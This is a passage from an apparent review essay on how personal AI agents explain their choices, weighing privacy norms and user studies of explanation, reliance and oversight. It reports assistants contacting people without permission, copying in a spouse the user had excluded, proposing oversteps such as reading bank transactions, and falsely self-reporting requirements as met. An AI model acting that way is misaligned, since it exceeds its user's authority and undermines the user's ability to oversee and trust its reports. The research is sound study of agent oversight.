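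EXPRES relies on an employer with the authority to rank everyone's reasons, but a dinner has no such person. No one has decided whether Tom's early start on Saturday outranks the user's gym session, so the agent has to judge that itself.

### Three answers to "why not Wednesday?"

Kraus and colleagues ask whether a school's scheduling system should tell one teacher about another's constraints, and whether it matters if the two are friends or have never met. One way to think about such questions is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who shares the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms people share it. For example, a doctor may describe a patient's symptoms to a specialist but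 not to the patient's employer.

What the agent may say about the dinner therefore depends on how it learned about Leah's appointment. If she wrote to the user, "I'm at the hospital on Wednesday", the agent may repeat that to the user but not to Priya and Tom, because she meant it for the user. Suppose instead the agent found the appointment in a calendar that Leah once shared with the user to plan a holiday. The user could look it up there, but Leah did not share the calendar so that software could search it for her medical appointments. The agent then has at least three possible answers.

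| Answer to the user | Is it true? | What it reveals about Leah | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full:** "Leah has a medical appointment on Wednesday." | Yes | Something about her health | Drop Wednesday, or ask Leah how she is |
| **Partial:** "Leah can't do Wednesday." | Yes | That she is busy | Drop Wednesday, or meet without her |
| **Evasive:** "Thursday worked best for the group." | Yes, but it suggests that Wednesday was possible | Nothing | Very little |

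The partial answer is best here. The user mainly needs to know whether Wednesday can still work, and the medical detail doesn't help with that. The evasive answer may hurt Leah, even though it looks safest for her. A user who thinks Wednesday was merely less popular may suggest it again to the whole group, and Leah would then have to refuse in front of everyone. A lie, such as saying the restaurant was full, would be worse, because the user could disprove it with one phone call and would then have reason to doubt the agent's other explanations.

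If the user asks why Leah can't come, the agent should say that it leaves that for her to explain. To keep this answer from seeming suspicious, it should withhold the other friends' reasons too. If it says that Tom has football and Priya has a late shift, but only that Leah "can't do Wednesday", the user can infer that Leah's reason is private.

Human agents must pass on facts that matter to the person they act for, but section 8.11 of the Restatement of Agency makes an exception for facts they cannot pass on without breaching a duty to somebody else. A personal AI agent can avoid much of this conflict by asking the user's friends only which evenings they can manage, so that it never learns most of their reasons for being unavailable.

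### What the agent tells the friends

The agent also has to explain the choice to the friends on its user's behalf. Priya, who wanted Tuesday, may ask why the dinner is on Thursday. Tuesday was a bad day for the user and Leah, so the agent could reply that "Tuesday is difficult for two of us". That hides little in a group of four, because Priya can work out who the two are by asking Tom whether Tuesday suited him. But the reply is true, and it lets Leah decide how much more to say.

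An agent should not invent reasons in its user's name. A model might easily write a false excuse such as "I'm away on Tuesday", because people often make such excuses. The user would then have lied to a friend without knowing it, and might later contradict the excuse.

The user also has private information to protect. The stored remark about a light sleeper may be a good reason to end the dinner early, but the friends need to know only the time. So the agent may need to give its user an explanation that it should not share with the friends. It may also have to withhold part of a friend's explanation from its user.

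### Asking first

An agent that sends a private detail to the wrong people can't repair the damage by explaining why it did so. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested whether assistants act only with permission. They work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the assistants tested. The assistants ran errands for Evan, a user played by a language model, in a simulated world where invented businesses and people reply to messages.

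In one type of trap, Evan's wording suggests sending a message but doesn't authorise it, such as "see what Dana thinks" about a draft he has not approved. In another, something Evan said privately could reach people who should not know it. One task requires the assistant to tell Evan's manager that he needs a day off without mentioning the health of someone called Harriet. This calls for a partial explanation like the one about Leah. Each trap has a matched control, the same errand with one change that means the assistant should go ahead, so an assistant that refused everything would fail the controls.

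The test covered OpenClaw, Fo with and without its guardrails (which check actions before they take effect), and three language models given a one-sentence instruction to act for the user.

| Assistant | Contacted someone without permission | Mishandled private details | User's replies per trap | User's replies per control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 55% | 38% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 18% | 0.42 | 0.16 |
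| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 26% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| OpenClaw | 19% | 42% | not recorded | not recorded |
| Fo without guardrails | 9% | 21% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Fo | 7% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The first two columns cover the traps of each type, and the reply counts cover all the traps and controls. Even without the guardrails, the rest of Fo's harness prevented most of the unwanted messages. It was less effective at keeping private details out of messages, and Fo without guardrails did no better at this than Claude Opus 5.5. The full version of Fo often included the private detail in its draft, but the guardrail usually removed it before the message was sent. Each percentage is based on only 42 to 69 runs.

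An honest report afterwards is a poor substitute for asking first, as one errand shows. Evan asked the assistant to email a building's manager, who replied asking it to email a moving company as well. All three language models emailed the company every time. Claude Opus 5.5 then told Evan exactly what it had done, and that it couldn't confirm the company was Evan's mover. Fo asked before emailing the company, explaining that Evan had told it to contact only the manager, and Evan said no.

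In another errand, Evan asked the assistant to leave his wife, Noor, off emails to tradespeople. The three models acknowledged the rule, but when a tile studio copied Noor into its reply, they copied her too in every run. Fo without guardrails made the same mistake. GLM 5.3 Flash accurately explained to Evan that it had included Noor because she was on the studio's email, but by then she had received the message she had asked not to get.

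Asking interrupts the user. On the controls, Evan had to reply to Fo 0.42 times per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 times for the three models. Over ten permitted errands, that is about four replies instead of two at most. Some of these replies were needed, because in some controls Evan gives permission only when the assistant asks. The simulated Evan also replied to plain reports. Unlike him, a real user might tire of questions and start approving by reflex, as Meta's executives fear. The privacy guardrail had a drawback too. In most of the messages it changed, it removed something Evan had wanted to share, such as travel dates.

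A company ran this test on its own product, in a world it built. The language model playing Evan also got 11% of its decisions wrong, although the researchers excluded the runs where those errors changed a grade. The gap between Fo and the three models in contacting people is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

Olieslagers and colleagues did not score the assistants' explanations, so their results can't show how much explanation a user still needs after giving permission. Fo's question about the movers worked because it included a reason. Without one, Evan would have had to guess why the assistant was hesitating. A good question gives the user part of the explanation while they can still act on it.

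A guardrail also has to cover the situations in which the agent should ask its user. Fo had no guardrail for accepting a meeting on a thread that Evan had handed over to it, and in that case it committed Evan as readily as it did without any guardrails. An agent that arranges a dinner is in much the same position, so its supplier would need a specific rule that it asks the user before confirming an evening.

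The user's permission isn't always enough, though. If the agent asked the user, "Leah has a medical appointment on Wednesday. May I tell the others?", it would already have revealed the appointment. Only Leah can give that permission, so the agent has to ask her or leave the appointment out of its explanation.

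## What lay users understand from an explanation

Before buying the washing machine, an agent might tell its user, "I take 'quiet' to mean as quiet as $700 allows." The user can correct that only if they see what it means for the purchase. Understanding is therefore best defined by what the user can do with an explanation. They should be able to:

- predict what the agent will choose next
- name a change that would make it choose differently
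- correct the agent when it has their preferences wrong

Suppose the agent is about to replace the dishwasher and explains that it will pay up to $20 more for each decibel by which a model is quieter. One model costs $60 more than another and is 4 decibels quieter. A user who understands the explanation can predict that the agent will buy the quieter model, and that it would buy the cheaper one if the price difference rose above $80. If the user would pay only $10 per decibel, they can tell the agent so, and it will buy the cheaper model.

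Users can feel informed by an explanation without understanding the agent. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. Trust is also distinct from understanding. A user may trust the agent because its past purchases turned out well, without knowing how it chooses. Another may understand how it chooses and trust it less because it pays more for quiet than they would. In the lab study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants trusted an AI adviser with an extroverted personality more than one with a conscientious personality, although the extroverted one gave worse advice.

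### A question about machine B

Suppose an agent explains its purchase like this: "I chose machine B because you asked for a quiet machine. B is quieter than A and within your $700 limit." The user rates the explanation five out of five for clarity. A researcher then asks which machine the agent would have bought if B had cost $690. The user says B, since $690 is still within the limit. In fact, the agent would have bought A if B had cost anything over $680.

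The user drew a sensible conclusion from an explanation that had no false facts but left out the trade-off. Adding "I would have bought A if B had cost more than $680" would let the user answer correctly without arithmetic, but it wouldn't help with the dishwasher. "I will pay up to $20 more for each decibel of quiet" covers both appliances, but the user has to multiply. To find out which sentence works better, a supplier has to ask ordinary people questions like this one.

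### Why people overrate their understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out step by step how each one works. The illusion was much weaker, or absent, for facts, procedures and the plots of films. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar drop when they examined the understanding of people without technical training who had used explanations of an AI model's predictions. Ratings that a supplier collects straight after users read an explanation are therefore likely to be too high.

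People may also accept a reason that contains no information. In an experiment that Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. When the favour was larger, 24% agreed whether they were given no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when they were given the real one.

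In 1985 Valerie Folkes replicated the photocopier result only in part, and found that people did respond to the content of the reason. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations in a meal recommendation app produced about as much trust as real ones, though the study had only 30 participants. "I bought B because it was the best match for you" is an empty explanation of this kind. The photocopier results suggest that users would be more likely to notice that it is empty when the purchase is a $640 machine than when it is toothpaste, but nobody in these studies was spending money.

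### Ways to measure understanding

**Satisfaction scales** measure how far users agree that an explanation has enough detail, seems complete or helps them judge when to trust the system. To check their scale, Hoffman and colleagues used good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The bad ones were sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors. Eight volunteers gave the good explanations an average of 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people. The scale can probably detect a sloppy explanation, but the test doesn't show whether it would detect a fluent, false one, which is the more likely problem with a language model. Hoffman and colleagues consider the scale valid, but researchers who used parts of it in 2026 say it has not yet been properly validated.

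**Comprehension questions** are about the content of an explanation, such as the most the agent will pay for one decibel. They identify users who skimmed or misread, but a user can answer by repeating the sentence without working out what it implies. They can also show how many people have trouble from the start. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) excluded 300 people who failed a simple check on reading the screen and the explanations, and kept 340. An agent's supplier can't exclude nearly half its customers, so accuracy figures from studies with such checks probably overstate how well ordinary users would do.

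**Predicting the system's choice** is harder to fake. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines, each with one stretch highlighted, and asked whether an AI would label each line A or B. The simulated AI chose A if a certain part of the line contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. The highlighting marked that part, but for some groups the researchers shifted it so that it was only partly correct. Participants practised 20 times with feedback and then made 20 predictions without it.

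| Correctness of the highlighting | Correct predictions | Named the real rule | Said they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

People in the last two groups did hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing, yet more than a third said they understood the AI. Averaged over all the groups, no satisfaction item had a correlation above .24 with correct predictions. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, the correlations reached only .28 to .43.

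Prediction tests can also mislead. With fully correct highlighting, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but only 12 of them could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. They may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, and patterns in wavy lines are harder to describe than differences between washing machines. A user could also score well with a crude rule. If the agent buys the quieter machine in eight of ten test cases, a user who always answers "the quieter one" scores 80% without reading the explanations. The test therefore needs a balanced set of cases and a comparison group that gets no explanation.

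**Predicting the choice after a change**, as in the $690 question, tests whether users know how much a feature matters. A harder test is to have them find the change themselves. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had participants first predict how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements, then alter one measurement to reverse its decision. When the explanation was a set of if-then rules, people predicted 74.8% of the wine decisions correctly while they could see the rules, but only 26.8% of their alterations reversed the decision. With numerical weights, 43.6% of the alterations worked. The gap between the two tasks somewhat exaggerates how much harder the second is, because a guess between two labels is right half the time and a random alteration may succeed less often.

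| Measure | What it catches | How it can mislead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction scale | Explanations that people find unclear or thin | Fluent but false explanations may score well | A minute or two per person |
| Comprehension questions | Users who skimmed or misread | Users can repeat the wording | A few minutes per person |
| Predicting a choice | Users who can't apply the explanation | Guesses and crude rules can succeed | £3 and about 12 minutes per person in Baer and colleagues' study |
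| Predicting after a change, or finding one | Users who know what matters but not how much | An extreme change works without much understanding | £7 and 51 minutes per person in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study, including ordinary predictions |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues paid their 340 participants about £2,380 in total, a small sum for a company whose agent has millions of users. Mayne and colleagues had language models make the predictions, which costs less than using people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models.

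Neither Baer nor Bin Rawshan and their colleagues tested whether people could correct a wrong preference. A supplier could test this by telling participants that quiet is worth $10 per decibel to them, letting them instruct the agent in their own words, and then having it choose between the two dishwashers. An instruction such as "I care less about noise" might not change its choice.

### Longer explanations and surer readers

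In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how explanations affect people's judgement of a model's answers. The 301 participants each saw 40 academic or trivia questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The researchers used AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that someone is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their answers, which participants did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

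Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no reason and only stated how sure the model was of its answer. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reason, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

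People thought an answer was less likely to be right when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When researchers selected only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a new analysis of existing responses, so the participants had not used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

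The models are now old, and the questions had right answers, whereas the choice between A and B depends partly on taste. But the effect of length comes from how people read, so it may well persist with newer models. A personal agent should give the two or three facts that decided the purchase and keep the rest for users who ask. It should also base its expressions of doubt on evidence. If the agent chose B in only six of ten runs with the listings in random order, the software could insert "I am not sure that B is better for you than A", instead of leaving the tone to the model.

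### Contrastive, full and no explanation

A contrastive explanation is shorter than a full one because it covers only the difference between two options. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested whether people also benefit more from it. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a design in which an agent picks its actions from an explicit tree of goals and conditions. Software can therefore read the reasons for an action from the tree, but a language model has no such tree.

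Participants read six scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. When the robot mixed the batter by hand, the full explanation included the robot's goals of making the mix and the pancakes, as well as its lack of a mixer. The contrastive explanation included only the missing mixer. Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or answered the questions about trust inconsistently.

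Median trust was lowest with full explanations. On a five-point scale, it was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with no explanation, and between 3 and 3.2 with full explanations. The scores with no explanation did not differ significantly from either of the others. In two scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given a full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce trust.

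It is still unclear whether contrastive explanations improve understanding, because Winikoff asked participants only how well they thought they understood. Their ratings were significantly higher for contrastive explanations than for full ones in just one of the six scenarios. Six tests at the usual 5% threshold have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Winikoff also cites an earlier experiment on self-driving cars, in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding over ordinary ones but did help people decide who was responsible for a collision or near miss.

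People favoured the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one case the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. That explains why it didn't toss the pancake, but a reader may have wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment, and the explanation left out that the first side was ready. A shopping agent can reduce the risk of such a misunderstanding by naming the alternative, as in "I bought B instead of the cheaper A because…", so that a user with a different question will notice that the agent hasn't answered it.

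### Explanations of financial advice

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested explanations on a decision like those a money-managing agent might make. They recruited 400 employees in South Korea whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI-recommended portfolio and could then revise their own. Participants could earn a bonus based on how their portfolio performed in a simulation.

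Half the participants saw a risky recommendation and half a cautious one. Some in each half also read a short paragraph on how the portfolio balanced higher returns against stability. If everyone had copied the advice, the two halves' choices would have been as far apart as the two recommendations. The actual gap was 32% of that distance without the paragraph and 41% with it, a difference that could have been due to chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the paragraph's effect between a 4-point decrease and a 22-point increase, so it may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

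Choi and colleagues did not test whether people understood the paragraph, but they came close when they later asked participants to compare their original portfolio with the AI's. Although 27% believed that their own offered both a higher return and a lower risk, this was true for only 3%. The figures for each product were on the screen throughout, but participants would have had to combine eleven returns and eleven measures of risk to compare the portfolios. One line with the expected return and risk of both portfolios might have been a better explanation.

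Other financial studies also found that people's impressions of an explanation were a poor guide to its value. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell found in 2023 that when automated investment services explained which features had influenced a recommendation, users sometimes trusted it more without understanding it better. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the University of Warwick gave 8,860 adults one of four kinds of explanation for imaginary credit decisions. Their paper, *Credit where credit is due* (2025), reports that people who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more able to judge its decisions but on average judged them worse.

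### Numbers, timing and follow-up questions

A precise number helps only if the user knows what to do with it. In another experiment, the FCA found that people poorly understood the annual percentage rate (APR), the standard measure of what credit costs per year. Many assumed that a low APR meant a low total cost, which isn't always true because the length of the loan matters too. If the user borrowed $640 for the washing machine and repaid it monthly, a loan at 10% over three years would cost about $103 in interest, while one at 20% over one year would cost about $71. An agent that chose the second loan should give the totals in dollars first, because a user who saw only the two rates might overrule a sound decision.

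The most useful evidence on timing is from Bin Rawshan and colleagues, who tested people with and without the explanation on the screen. People who had learned if-then rules predicted 78.7% of the mushroom decisions correctly when they could see the rules and 63.9% when they could not. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for people who had learned numerical weights. The drop for rules is another reason to show a rule such as "never pay more than $20 per decibel" on the approval screen, and not just in a welcome message that the user read weeks earlier.

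It might also help to let users think before they read an explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects people's judgement of their own abilities, and recommends that users make a prediction before a system reveals its reasoning. They would then notice where the two differ. During setup, a shopping agent could show two machines, ask which one the user expects it to buy, and then explain its choice. Doing this for every purchase would take too much attention, and it hasn't been tested with shopping agents.

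Steyvers, Winikoff and Choi all gave their participants fixed texts, so their results can't establish whether users understand more when they can ask follow-up questions. Such questions seem likely to help, because users differ in what they want to know. Hoffman and colleagues list questions that lead people to seek an explanation, including "Why didn't it do z?" and what the system would have done in other circumstances. But a conversation could also backfire, since every answer adds words and longer explanations make people more confident. A supplier could test this by letting half the participants ask questions and comparing how well the two halves predict the agent's next purchase.

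Financial knowledge may make less difference than one would expect, at least when people rate their own. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were not significantly better at judging the model's answers on it. In the pension experiment, people who wrongly thought their own portfolio was better followed the advice less, even after the researchers controlled for financial literacy and comprehension. An agent should therefore not switch to technical explanations just because its user claims to be an expert.

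These findings may not apply to the people who need the most help, because Baer and colleagues recruited only people with a university degree, and Choi and colleagues only employees with a pension. A supplier could give its test users a short quiz on interest and inflation, as Choi and colleagues did, and report separately how well those with low scores predict what the agent will buy.

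## Whether explanations help users catch bad decisions

Appropriate reliance means accepting an agent's sound decisions and rejecting its bad ones. Accepting a bad decision is overreliance, and rejecting a sound one is underreliance. Understanding an explanation doesn't prevent either mistake. A user may know that the agent pays up to $20 per decibel and still approve machine B out of habit, without considering whether quiet is worth that much to them.

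Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, of which 20 are bad, and users review all of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Sound decisions rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Times the user is right, out of 100 | 80 | 84 |

Without explanations, users correctly reject 8 bad decisions and accept 72 sound ones. They are right 80 times, as often as a user who approved everything unread. With explanations, they reject 6 bad decisions and accept 78 sound ones, so they are right 84 times. A supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations made its users more accurate, although they caught fewer of the agent's errors.

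With explanations, users in this example object half as often, and 6 of their 8 objections are justified, compared with 8 of 16 without them. They judge decisions more accurately overall but can still lose more money. If accepting a bad decision wastes $80 (the price difference between machines A and B) and rejecting a sound one wastes $5 worth of time, users lose 12 × $80 + 8 × $5 = $1,000 without explanations and 14 × $80 + 2 × $5 = $1,130 with them. Users with explanations accept two more bad decisions and reject six fewer sound ones, so they lose more overall whenever accepting a bad decision costs more than three times as much as rejecting a sound one.

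Accuracy becomes even less informative as agents improve. Suppose only 2 decisions in 100 are bad, and users reject bad decisions and sound decisions each at the same rate as before. Explanations then raise users' accuracy from 89% to about 96%, even though users with explanations catch a smaller share of the bad decisions than users without them. A user who approved everything would be 98% accurate without catching any bad ones. A useful test therefore measures both the share of bad decisions users catch and the share of sound decisions they approve.

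### The earlier dispute

Researchers disagreed about the value of explanations before anyone had a personal agent. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

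Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues replied in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of working it out themselves. Their participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route much quicker to check than to find.

By this reasoning, a shopping agent's explanation should help when it includes something the user can check quickly. If the agent says "B is 6 decibels quieter than A and costs $80 more" and links to both listings, the user can verify that in a minute, while comparing the whole market might take an evening. But the user can check "I found nothing better" only by repeating the search.

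Also in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Participants chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but people liked the most effective designs least. A supplier that chose a design by customer ratings might therefore reject the one that best reduced overreliance.

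Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a similar arrangement in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, each human team answered first, then saw suggestions with explanations from two AI teammates before giving a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But answering first had a drawback, because when one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. A user who has already guessed "machine B" may likewise stop looking once anything confirms that guess.

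The players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how people rely on an agent that carries out everyday tasks. The 248 participants supervised the agent in six tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a flight booking. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment.

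The researchers varied how much participants could intervene. About half could edit the plan. In each half, some could correct each action before the agent carried it out, while the others had to accept whatever it did. Three of the original plans were correct and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

The results for the 63 people who could change nothing show how little their trust had to do with the agent's performance.

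| Task | Original plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with the right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

The currency task required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it missed a transaction every time. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

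He and colleagues call trust calibrated when a participant trusts a correct plan or distrusts a flawed one. Across the four groups, between 3% and 27% of participants had calibrated trust in the flawed plans, compared with 75% to 97% in the correct ones. The average was about 50% in every group, the same score someone would get by trusting all six original plans. The measure is harsh in counting trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, since that plan usually worked.

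Letting people intervene didn't improve their calibration on average, and it had mixed effects on outcomes. Editing the currency plan raised the success rate from 0% to between 10% and 13%. Editing the alarm plan, which was already correct, lowered success from 95% to 75% when the agent then acted alone. Checking each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where success rose from 6% to 23%. Participants who intervened also reported more effort and less confidence.

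He and colleagues suspect that people trusted flawed plans because the plans were well organised and covered most of each request. Jang and Sundar recommend showing users something close to such a plan before an agent starts. The experiment had no group without a plan, so it can't establish that plans made people more trusting, but most people who read a flawed plan did not notice its flaws. After seeing the result of the currency exchange, 48% of the people who could change nothing distrusted it, but by then real money would already have been exchanged.

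The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared. A current agent should fail at far fewer of these tasks, but users' ability to catch its errors may not have changed as much. A better model writes plans that are at least as convincing, so its remaining errors could be harder to spot.

### Checking the work of newer agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in the record of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company asked the agent, among other things, how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.

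The record was too long for people to read closely, so the researchers tried three shorter displays in a second study, again with 12 people. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a paragraph linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

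People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by writing that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A shopping agent could similarly win approval by reporting that it had searched five shops, compared prices and read reviews. That report may be true even if the agent copied a noise figure wrongly.

A third study combined the checklist with the full record and used runs by GPT-5. Another 12 people each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% with the ordinary record to 77.1% with the combined display.

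| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display, and their accuracy improved only because they raised two fewer false alarms. Those who missed errors also became more confident. Those who caught an error took about 230 seconds instead of 271. With only 12 participants, these differences are all imprecise, but the accuracy figure alone would have given a misleading impression of the display.

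The checklist may have contributed to that confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based it on the agent's own reports, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A personal agent's harness should show a tick only after independently checking the requirement, for example by comparing the price in the order with the $700 limit.

### Hidden faults and visible alarms

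In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied faults that give no warning. They asked 36 people who knew at least some Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's work was correct in two tasks and contained a hidden fault that passed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. The participants weren't lay users, but a hidden fault in code resembles an order with the right total but the wrong size.

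Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-rated beginners fixed 16.7% of the faults and advanced programmers 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. So practice delegating tasks may not teach people to check the results.

Visible failures were much easier to deal with, and they may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second figure comes from six people, so it needs a larger test. If that test confirms it, an occasional obvious mistake would do little to keep the user of a mostly reliable agent alert.

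Feedback seemed to help more. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Practice may explain part of the increase. A personal agent could give similar feedback in a monthly note, such as "You approved two purchases last month that cost more than an equally good alternative."

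These results favour alarms that appear only when an order breaks one of the user's rules over constant explanations, because such an alarm gives the user a specific reason to look. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* and argue for having experts verify an AI's outputs instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. People won't hire an expert to verify a washing machine order, but ordinary code can check its price, size and delivery date. Code can't check whether the user would rather have saved the $80, so that decision still needs an explanation.

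### A day with an assistant that oversteps

The participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) were closer to the people who use Muse. Yan excluded anyone who worked in the software industry and analysed data from 113 people, who each supervised a personal assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

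One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. All three groups saw the same plain description of each action.

| | User decides every action | Model refers some actions | User sets rules first |
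|---|---|---|---|
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules gave the weakest protection because people seldom used them to decide anything. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. All three groups let through most of the required actions and reported a strong sense of control, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in protection. Some of the third group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less certain.

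Even people who approved or rejected every action themselves let through about 40% of those that went beyond the request, and they spent only about eight seconds on each decision. But some of these approvals may have been sensible, because an action can go beyond the request without being bad for the user. For example, 30 of the 34 people in that group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Researchers testing reliance therefore need to establish what each user wants before they count an approval as a mistake.

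Yan did not vary the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a reason such as "I want to read your bank transactions to help with the trip budget" would have made people more or less careful. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents, which found that the method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. This gives some support to preventing oversteps, for example by having the harness block access to bank records during a shopping task.

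### Influence that users don't notice

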